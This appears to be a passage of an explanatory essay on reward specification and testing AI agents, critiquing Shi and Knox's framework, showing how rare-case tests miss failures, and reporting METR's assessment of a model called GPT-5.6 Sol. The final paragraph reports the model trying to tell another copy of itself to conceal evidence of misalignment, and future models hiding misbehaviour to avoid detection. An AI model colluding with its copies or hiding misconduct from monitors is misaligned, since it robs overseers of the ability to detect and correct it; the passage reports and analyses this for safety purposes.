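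Shi and Knox report no user study and no trained agent, so the case for their framework is still theoretical. The framework assumes that a weighted sum can represent the person's preferences and that the person's answers are consistent. The questions also can't reveal a missing term, because no question will mention medical records, for example, if the designer never thought of them.

Another concern is that the framework lets a designer drop an outcome variable and use its causes instead if they are easier to measure. This could mean rewarding steps towards a goal instead of the goal itself, as with the AI therapist.

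### Tests of the agent

Even a perfect result on one of these tests would reveal little about the agent. The mouse that ran to the corner had exactly the right reward function. Testers can examine the agent's behaviour directly, but can easily miss rare situations. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random mazes has a 99% chance of including no such maze.

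A very capable system might also appear to behave well in a test because it is hiding its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. It gave OpenAI credit for monitoring the model closely inside the company and for not training against its written reasoning, since such training would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. But OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.
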